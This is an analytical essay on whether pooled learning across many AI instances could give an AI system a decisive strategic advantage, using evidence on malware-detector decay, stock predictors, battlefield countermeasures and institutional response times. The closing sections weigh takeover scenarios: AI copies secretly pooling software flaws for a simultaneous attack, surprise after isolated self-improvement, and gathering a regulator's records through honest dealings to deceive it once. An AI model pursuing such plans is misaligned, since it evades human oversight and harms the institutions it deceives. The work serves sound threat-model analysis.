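In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues tested how long malware classifiers stay useful. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on the apps from each later month. Many earlier studies had split their apps at random, so their classifiers could be trained on apps newer than the ones they were tested on.

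The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, a well-known classifier called Drebin scored 0.91. When it was trained only on data from 2014, it averaged 0.58 over the next 24 months. Another classifier, MaMaDroid, dropped from 0.83 to 0.32 in the same comparison.

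In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed 259,230 apps through 2018. Drebin's average score was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. The decline was uneven. The quarterly score had fallen to 0.31 by the start of the third year, and its recovery to 0.55 late in the fourth would have given an operator no warning of the drop to 0.14 in the final quarter.

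Retraining recovers much of the loss. Each month, the researchers added some of the new apps, correctly labeled, to Drebin's training data, starting with those it had classified with the least confidence.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

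The first 2,000 labels produced nearly half of the total improvement, while the last 150,000 added only 0.03. An operator with many instances may therefore gain more from finding the few new cases that its system handles badly than from recording every case.

Labelling takes time, though. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. According to *CITADEL* (2025), a paper on training detectors with few labels, more than 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month. At 80 a day, labelling just 1% of a month's samples would take over five weeks. Security firms may also need weeks to agree on whether a new variant is malicious. This wait acts like the sharing delay in the earlier formulas, and adding instances can't shorten it unless they also speed up the labelling.

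The newest measurements, from *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), cover a longer period. The team collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because it had too few apps. They trained six types of model on the 2013 apps, using features that can be read without running the app. The average F1 score was about 0.90 on apps from 2014, 0.41 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.32 on apps from 2018 onwards. Results varied widely within each period, but most of the decline clearly happened within four years.

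Kamol and colleagues also tested two methods of adapting to the changes, and both methods' scores fell over time even though each received 400 new labels a month. One scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 from 2018 onwards. The other fell to 0.21 in the last period, which was worse than the models that were not updated after 2013.

### Did the malware authors react?

These studies measure the speed of the decline much better than its cause. Android and the tools programmers use to write apps also change over time. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware. Such changes can make a detector less accurate even if no malware author has tried to evade it.

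Kan and colleagues found slower decay on other platforms. A classifier for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, although ten weeks may be too short for much to change. Malware authors want to avoid detection on every platform, but Kan and colleagues suggest that decay was slower on these two because Windows develops more slowly and the PDF format is stable.

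In their Android results, the share of Drebin's alarms that were correct stayed stable during the first two years, while the share of malware it caught fell. If new kinds of harmless app had been the main problem, false alarms should have risen. It seems more likely that Drebin was missing malware that no longer resembled the 2014 samples. The people writing the malware may have been evading detectors, or just writing new programs for new versions of Android. Pendlebury and colleagues left out deliberate attacks on a classifier, which they describe as a worst case of drift.

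An experiment could separate these causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose temporarily replacing a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, then reversing the pattern at regular intervals. If one kind of app becomes rarer whenever the pattern marks it as malware and returns whenever the pattern marks it as harmless, the predictions are causing the change. The method worked well on artificial data and on real datasets to which the researchers had added changes of this kind. They knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected a change of this kind that was already there. A security company might be reluctant to run the experiment, because it would have to let some malware through on purpose.

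Recent systems suggest another way to slow the decline. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that examine what an app does when it runs, with no training on earlier malware. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the group's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026), which tests a similar system of agents, reports 71% accuracy for CL-Malware on apps from 2021, so the size of the gap depends partly on the test.

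These results fit the earlier distinction between an opponent's habits and facts he can't easily change. A thief can rewrite the code of a password-stealing app, but the new version still has to steal passwords. However, the models behind these agents presumably learned from text written after 2021, which may have described the malware in the tests. Some malware also stays inactive while a detector is monitoring it, and *Moirae* caught only about 77% of malicious apps in 2021.

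### Stock-market predictors

In finance, researchers can separate flukes from adaptation more easily, because they know when each lesson became public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a feature of a company, such as its recent share price or its spending on new equipment, that has helped forecast which shares will do better than others. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst.

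They compared each predictor's returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the interval between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication. If the return was a fluke, it should disappear as soon as the original data end, before most investors can know about it. If investors learn from the published paper and trade on it, the return should fall further after publication. If the return is a reward for taking risk, publication should make no difference.

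The average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that flukes could explain, because some investors had probably seen the research early. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

Other changes in the market support this explanation. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and investors bet more heavily against the shares with poor prospects. Returns fell further where trading was cheaper and less risky. The returns from published predictors also began to rise and fall together, as one would expect if the same investors were using many of them.

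The decline is slow by the standards of malware. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), returns are about 25% lower three years after the original data end, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. The paper estimates that flukes and selective publication account for only about 12 of those 50 percentage points. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, papers appeared nearly five years after their data ended, so much of the decline probably happens before a typical paper is published.

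Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on the role of publication in the fall of predictors' returns. Without using economic theory, they searched 29,000 simple accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the same years as 200 published predictors. After the original periods ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average and the selected ratios kept 51%. Investors can't have read about most of these ratios in a journal, yet the ratios' returns fell by almost the same proportion.

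The two findings may still be compatible. Many of the ratios cover the same themes as published research, such as investment and the issue of new shares, so investors who traded on a published predictor could have removed the profit from similar unpublished ones. The market as a whole also changed. Chen and colleagues took the strongest ratios from 1963 to 1980 and found that their average return didn't decline until 2004, then fell to about 40% of its original level. Other researchers attribute the decline to the rise of the internet as well as learning from academic papers. Either way, lessons kept secret within a trading system could lose their value because rivals had learned something similar.

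Rivals also need to be able to act on what they know. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 national markets and found that the returns from trading on them reliably fell after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same papers, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept them from correcting the prices.

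*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examines 72 predictors and finds that their Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, falls by about half after publication. The fall is larger for newer predictors, by about five percentage points for each later year of publication. Investors may have become quicker to exploit new research. But researchers may also have searched the same data so thoroughly that more of their later discoveries were flukes. The paper finds evidence for this too, since predictors that take more steps to calculate decline further.

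### Traders who learn from one another's noise

Historical data can't show what would happen if many AI systems learned to trade in the same market, because their trades would change the prices. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) built a simulated market to study this, with prices based on ten large American companies. One, two or five AI traders each divided their money between a share and a safe investment, and learned from the returns. The researchers compared the AI traders with ideal traders who understood exactly how prices formed.

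| Traders | Combined wealth, as a share of the company's value | Ideal return per period | AI return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | about 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | about −1.8% |

Even the ideal traders earned less when they had more money, because their own purchases raised the price of the share they wanted. Competition among five traders reduced profits further. The AI traders had another problem because each had to experiment to learn, and its experiments moved the prices the others were learning from.

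To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader alongside four ideal ones and then put it into a market with four ordinary AI traders. In the largest market, it earned 2.8% more per period than a trader that had learned among other experimenting AIs. A second comparison suggests a smaller gain, of about one percentage point, when the other AI traders stopped experimenting but kept their imperfect strategies. Most of the shortfall came from the difficulty of finding the best reply to those strategies.

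These simulations have at most five traders, so they don't measure how fast a real market would adapt, but they suggest that a trading strategy that succeeds on old prices may fail once many instances use it. An operator that ran all five traders could at least prevent them from experimenting at the same time.

### Weapons and countermeasures in Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine have adapted in weeks or months. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. After six weeks the rate was 6%, because Russian forces had learned to jam the signals. The *Washington Post*, citing Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that the success rate had fallen below 10% over months.

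The two accounts give different speeds but the same cause. The cause is also easier to establish here than in malware detection, because a jammer affects the shell only if someone has decided to interfere with its guidance. Still, these are wartime reports rather than controlled tests, and the choice of targets may also have changed.

The contest between Russia and Ukraine over small attack drones has gone through several rounds. Pilots steer these drones by video, usually over a radio link, so both armies used jammers to break the connection. Drone units responded by changing frequencies. In 2024, Russian forces began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, and Ukraine introduced its own. The cable adds weight and can snag or break.

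Countermeasures can greatly reduce an advantage without ending it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Yet small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. The drones were cheap enough to be worth using even though most failed. An AI system with many instances could also keep using a method that rarely works, as long as each attempt uses few resources.

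### How quickly institutions respond

Institutions responded to AI at very different speeds in 2026. The fastest response involved HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. On 28 July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to a September article by PostQuantum.com.

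They could act quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK and they didn't need anyone else's agreement. Replacing a method already in use takes much longer. In 2005, researchers announced a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method of computing digital fingerprints, but in 2022 the US standards agency gave government users until the end of 2030 to stop relying on it. Both weaknesses are mathematical facts that no response can remove, so the value of knowing about them depends on how long people keep using the methods.

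Governments can act quickly when they already have a suitable legal power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic therefore lost and regained the ability to offer these models within 19 days, without any new law, though the dates don't show how long the department took to decide on the withdrawal.

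New legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. On 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. Popular chatbots had appeared in the meantime, which led lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose models.

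A company that had learned to operate under the old rules could keep using most of those lessons for years, and it knew from the Act's timetable when many of them would expire. An export-control order gives much less warning, so an operator can't assume that a regulator will stay slow because its last law took five years. The operator would need to know which powers the regulator already has, and records of past legislation may not include a case where the regulator used them.

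### Opponents who pool what they learn

Rivals can pool their lessons by publishing in finance journals. Security companies do it more directly through VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs and shares the results. Kamol and colleagues report that it processes about 1.8 million samples a day. Banks also exchange warnings about attacks through an industry group called FS-ISAC. If an AI system attacked a thousand companies in the same way, the first company to detect it could help protect the rest.

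Defenders can share a file faster than they can agree on whether it is malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that VirusTotal's verdicts become stable only after about a year. Like Kamol and colleagues, they counted an app as malware only if at least four antivirus programs had flagged it. A shared warning can therefore reach every defender in minutes but still leave them unsure whether to act on it.

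People can also learn from the system that beats them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs became stronger than people, the players made significantly better decisions and more often chose moves that nobody had played before in the same position. These new moves also tended to be better.

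Part of the improvement may be imitation, since professionals study the moves that programs recommend and a program graded their play. Imitation would still help them against similar programs. Anyone who can see a strong program's games can learn from them, and more copies in use produce more games to study. But the professionals have not caught up. Even Shin Jin-seo needed his two-stone head start to beat KataGo.

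### How long each advantage lasted

The periods below begin at different points, because the sources measure different things. In the malware and finance cases, they measure partial declines.

| Advantage | How long it lasted | What ended or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the HAWK signature scheme | One day after publication | The designers withdrew HAWK before anyone had deployed it |
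| Uninterrupted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Until 12 June 2026, then restored after 19 days | The Commerce Department applied export controls |
| Accurate Excalibur shells | Six weeks in one account, months in another | Russian forces jammed the satellite signals |
| A malware detector trained on 2014 apps | F1 score down by a third after 13 to 15 months | Malware and Android both changed, in unknown proportions |
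| Published predictors of share returns | Returns down by half about ten years after the original data ended | Investors traded on them, trading became easier, and some were flukes |
| Accounting ratios that worked from 1963 to 1980 | Full returns until 2004, then about 40% | Probably faster information and investors who learned similar lessons |
| Offering general-purpose AI in the EU without the risk of fines under the AI Act | Until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal | The Commission's new powers took effect |
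| Strong Go programs against people in ordinary play | More than ten years so far | Nothing yet, although people have improved |

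## What follows for a strategic advantage from collective learning

The claim that pooled learning could give an AI system a strategic advantage needs four premises:

1. The system's instances gather experience that is relevant to the contests that matter.
2. The operator can combine this experience quickly enough to use it.
3. The lessons keep their value after opponents respond.
4. The resulting lead adds up from one contest to the next.

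How well each premise holds depends on the kind of lesson.

| | Facts no opponent can change | Opponents' habits | How opponents adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can instances gather it? | Often, sometimes in simulation | Only from contact with the opponent | Only by acting and waiting for a reaction |
| Does sharing have to be fast? | No | Yes | Less so |
| Does it outlast the response? | Yes | Only until the opponent changes | Until the opponent does something new |
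| Does it help in the next contest? | Yes | Rarely | Against similar opponents |

Knowledge of facts comes closest to meeting all four premises, but rivals can usually discover the same facts. Knowledge of one opponent's habits is harder for rivals to get but goes out of date sooner.

### Where the experience comes from

Some deployed systems already learn from use. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers' code and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Every request trains it on the same task, predicting which edits programmers will accept.

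Contests with institutions give AI copies far less to learn from. Patel argues that models improve quickly only on tasks they can repeat many times under identical conditions. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, but they can't rerun an election or lawsuit. The result may also take months or years, and nobody can go back and change one move to see whether it mattered.

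*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) adds that for most tasks the written record contains advice and commentary but no trace of anyone doing the task. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some of the missing data don't exist yet, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when somebody makes them an offer.

Simulation might fill part of the gap. Patel describes a speculative method he calls dreaming, in which a model builds its own practice environments. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for each step of a real one and would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. But an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a regulator because its rules are fixed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the AI researchers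 Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from experience.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation, and privacy concerns may stop organisations from sharing it. They add that some knowledge requires experiments on people, which societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up quickly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how fast companies could expand their tests.

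*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades spent on self-driving cars must reflect how inefficiently current AI systems learn from data, and that this could improve. It also asks how efficient ChatGPT would have to become before it could extract useful lessons from a few hundred million conversations a day.

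This reply works well for driving, because the physics of a car doesn't change when a computer learns it. It works less well for courts and regulators, because a more efficient learner needs fewer verdicts but still has to wait for each one. Reed answers that even an enormous gain in efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. Together, these arguments suggest that the first premise is strong for everyday work, where instances get many quick results, and weak for rare dealings with powerful institutions.

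### Getting the lessons into one model

Cursor Tab can learn from all its users because they all teach it the same thing. Patel notes that no comparable system yet learns different things for different users, since one session contains too little data to improve a model's weights by the usual methods. He thinks much of what an AI worker needs to know is specific to one company and can't go into a shared training run.

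One possible remedy is on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, a model has the whole session in its working memory and makes better predictions than the original model. The operator trains the original to make the same predictions without access to the session. This requires no external measure of success, but the model must have learned the right thing during the session.

Patel's later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), assumes that such methods will work. He imagines a base model that changes every day as it learns from millions of sessions. He concedes that merging many separately trained versions may be harder than updating one customer's version, but he expects developers to solve this too. He also expects them to overcome companies' reluctance to share data by charging less to companies that share or by refusing the best models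 to those that don't.

Others expected frequent updates to come sooner. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes a reply by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who pictured developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs, before better methods replaced this one. Such a schedule would remove most of the delay of releasing new weights every few months.

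Daily updates also give opponents a way to corrupt the shared model. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a hidden malicious tendency in it. An opponent who succeeded could affect every instance within a day, and the operator would have less time to test each update. Engineering may soon make the second premise true, but an operator facing hostile users might still choose to share learning more slowly than it could.

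### When exposure makes opponents change faster

The earlier formula for a drifting opponent treated his speed of change as independent of the number of instances. A larger deployment gives opponents more to notice and more reason to respond. The following model is an illustration of what could happen then, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that the opponent's drift per day depends on the number of instances N as

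D = 0.001 × N^b.

The exponent b measures how strongly opponents react to exposure. If b is 0, they don't react to it at all, and if b is 1, doubling the number of instances doubles the drift. With one habit to learn and a delay of one day before lessons reach every instance, the earlier formula gives

error = 3(D/(4N))^(1/3) + D.

| Instances | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
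| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.14 | Useless |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.038 | Useless | Useless |

"Useless" means an error above 0.5, because someone who always guesses 50% can never be off by more than that.

When b is 0.5, the first hundred instances cut the error almost in half. The error is lowest at 500 instances, at about 0.09, but is higher again at ten thousand. Beyond roughly 24,000, it is higher than it would be for one instance learning alone. At 500 instances, the best window has shrunk to one day, the same as the delay. With more instances than that, the extra records reduce the error by less than the opponent increases it by changing during the delay.

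Faster sharing greatly raises the best number of instances. If lessons arrive within an hour, the best number is about 59,000, with an error of 0.04. If they take 30 days, it is three, with an error of 0.21. A lone instance that used its own notes immediately would do slightly better than those three.

Without any delay, the error is 0.19 × N^((b − 1)/3). Adding instances therefore reduces the error if b is below 1, makes no difference if b is exactly 1, and increases the error if b is above 1. With b at 1.5, for example, a hundred instances would have an error of 0.41.

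Exposure causes the harm here, since sharing reduces error once the instances are in use. If ten thousand instances with b = 0.5 each relied on their own notes, their error would be about 0.88, compared with 0.14 when they pool them. An operator could also let many instances observe while only a few act. If ten thousand watched the opponent without his noticing and only a hundred used the pooled lesson, he would adapt only as fast as he does against a hundred, and the error would be 0.029.

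A higher error per contest doesn't always mean a smaller total gain. Ten thousand contests with an error of 0.14 may well produce a larger gain than 500 contests with an error of 0.09. The operator can use the model to see when a lesson becomes less accurate, but still has to work out whether the lesson is worth using.

### What makes opponents react strongly

Visible conduct raises b. Patel explains that a developer can't train a thousand agents on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. A single agent might pass for a customer. Conduct that looks ordinary however many agents do it, such as asking a supplier for a discount, should provoke a weaker reaction than conduct that forms an obvious pattern.

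Opponents who share information also react more strongly. If a thousand firms each deal with one instance and never compare notes, each firm sees the same amount of AI behavior however large the pool becomes, so b should be close to 0. If they all report to one trade association, the association sees a thousand times as much as any member. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build early-warning systems and quickly pass information to those who need to defend themselves, which amounts to raising b in this model.

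But opponents adapt more slowly when changing is harder. A smuggler can switch gates in an evening, but a company may have to replace its purchasing software and retrain its staff. Barriers to trading may also have made investors outside the United States slower to adapt.

A high cost of adapting can also make the reaction sudden. Suppose a company would have to spend $1 million to change its purchasing system, and each instance that exploits the system costs it $2,000 a year. With 100 instances, the company loses $200,000 a year and may put up with it. With 1,000, it loses $2 million a year and has good reason to change the system. A smooth curve like N^b would describe this reaction badly, and an operator that extrapolated from its first hundred instances would expect no reaction.

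Public institutions can behave similarly after a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices that automated trading is thought to have helped cause. It led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

No particular value of b has been established. The studies of malware and share prices measured how fast lessons lost their value, but did not test whether they lost it faster when more systems used them. An operator could estimate b by using a lesson at different scales in separate markets, provided the opponents in those markets don't communicate.

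### Whether the lead adds up

Patel changed his view of the fourth premise during 2026. In December 2025, he expected that the first developer to make progress on learning from deployment would not gain a runaway lead. He pointed out that earlier feedback loops, such as learning from users' chats, had done little to reduce competition between developers. By August 2026, he was predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. The best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve it, which would attract still more users. Customers would also find it hard to leave, because they would be replacing an AI worker that had months of experience in their organisation.

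These two views are compatible, because each additional instance can improve the model less than the one before while the developer with more instances stays ahead. Under the cube-root law for a steadily drifting opponent, a pool ten times as large as its rival has slightly less than half the error. Halving the error takes eight times as many instances, so the lead grows by itself only if a developer with half its rival's error gets more than eight times the use. If it gets less, the gap narrows. Switching costs could preserve a lead even when this condition isn't met, since they keep customers who would otherwise leave for a better model.

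Patel also describes how a leader could fall behind by delaying release. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, any competitor that released a weaker model during those four months would have gained a head start in learning from public use.

A lead over other developers also differs from a lead over courts, armies or governments. A company can dominate the market for AI services because its system writes better software, but its experience with software may not help it much against a regulator. It can still use its knowledge of facts and, to some extent, of how similar institutions react.

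The contests also have to be reasonably independent for a modest lead in each to make overall success almost certain. A system with a 60% chance of winning each contest has about a 97% chance of winning most of a hundred independent ones. If all hundred depend on the same lesson, the system wins or loses them together, and its chance remains 60%. Weaknesses that every copy shares make the results less independent. Patel expects AI systems to become more varied as they learn from different experiences, which would reduce the risk of shared weaknesses but make their lessons harder to merge.

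Winning most contests wouldn't be enough to give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Opponents who lose 97 of 100 contests may still prevent world domination if the three they win decide who controls electricity, weapons or the system's own computers. They have strong reason to concentrate their efforts on those three.

### Can institutions keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Its gains took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to appear in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

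The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters set the pace, rather than cautious hospitals or courts. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group also expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years of 2025, and thinks a superintelligent system could then influence bureaucracies to remove obstacles.

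Both sides mainly discuss how fast people will adopt AI, but that doesn't determine how fast they will respond to someone else's AI. An agency that rarely changes its procedures will be slow to use AI, but it may also be an especially good target for a pool of AI copies that has learned those procedures. Rapid adoption can help defenders, because officials who already use AI could notice an unusual pattern sooner and rewrite their procedures faster.

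Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in their later essay. They write that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. When the first computer worms spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading websites, and for a short time defenders could not respond adequately. The defenders recovered through better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also had the same flaw-finding tools as the attackers and better access to the systems being tested.

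This history supports the view that societies can adapt without banning a technology, but the authors don't claim that adaptation is automatic. They describe the American government's record on this kind of preparation as underwhelming, and blame a political process in which too many people can block a decision. They also excluded military AI from their original argument, so we can't infer much from it about the contests where a strategic advantage would matter most.

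"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do. This may be the paper's more relevant claim for pooled learning. If the prediction is right, a pool could study a million reactions and still not predict the next one much better than a good team of analysts. That would limit what pooling could teach about how opponents will react, which is the most useful kind of lesson when opponents adapt. If an AI system clearly beat such teams at forecasting how institutions react, the case for an advantage from pooled learning would be considerably stronger.

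Daily learning would create a new problem for regulators. Patel argues that a safety test before release makes little sense for a model that changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. A regulator inspecting quarterly would see one of about ninety daily versions. It could respond to conduct that lasted for months but might never examine the version responsible for an incident.

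### A single contest

Opponents can't adapt to something that happens only once and ends before they respond. Reed describes, and rejects, a version of this idea in which AI research speeds up inside data centres, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, and the results take the world by surprise. The size of b would then hardly matter, because the contest would be over before any drift began.

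The operator also has no records from that contest. Reed compares the operator's position to his own when he plays *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing detailed plans, and within about five minutes of play they no longer predict anything. He suspects that an AI system that had improved itself in isolation would fare just as badly in the real world. His games are an anecdote, and a powerful AI system might plan much better than he does. Still, they illustrate why opponents can adapt a great deal within one contest if it lasts twelve hours and they can see the board.

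Rehearsing each step of a plan separately helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the chances at each step are independent. If the steps are unfamiliar and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan works about 11% of the time. Thorough pooled experience could raise the chance at each step to 95%, and the whole plan would then work about 60% of the time. But opponents may behave differently when the stakes are higher, so a step that worked in a thousand small disputes may not have a 95% chance in a large one.

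A pool could also learn during the contest. In the earlier example with two known routines, a lone inspector needed about ten nights to tell which one a smuggler was following. Ten instances could find out in one night by watching ten smugglers who follow the same routine but choose their gates independently. Reed discusses a more extreme possibility, in which an AI system leaves the data centre with few relevant skills and then learns everything it needs almost at once. He doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without real and varied problems to test it on.

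Surprise works best when it relies on facts that opponents could change if they knew about them. A flaw in a widely used program, for example, remains until somebody repairs it. AI copies that found a thousand such flaws by studying the code and pooled their findings could keep the flaws secret and exploit them all on the same day, without needing to predict how anybody would behave. The owners could repair the flaws afterwards, but that might be too late to prevent the damage. Defenders can limit this opportunity by searching the same code first, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to have access to AI tools for finding flaws.

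Apart from such flaws, an operator has to choose between surprise and experience. Keeping a system hidden stops opponents from studying it but also deprives it of practice against them, while releasing it lets them adapt. An operator might avoid part of this choice by having the system learn through dealings that nobody minds. For example, a system that helps companies prepare honest applications to a regulator would give the operator records of thousands of the regulator's decisions, and the regulator would have no reason to change how it makes them. The operator could then use that knowledge against the regulator once. But the records would show only how the regulator treats honest applicants, not how it behaves when it discovers a deception.
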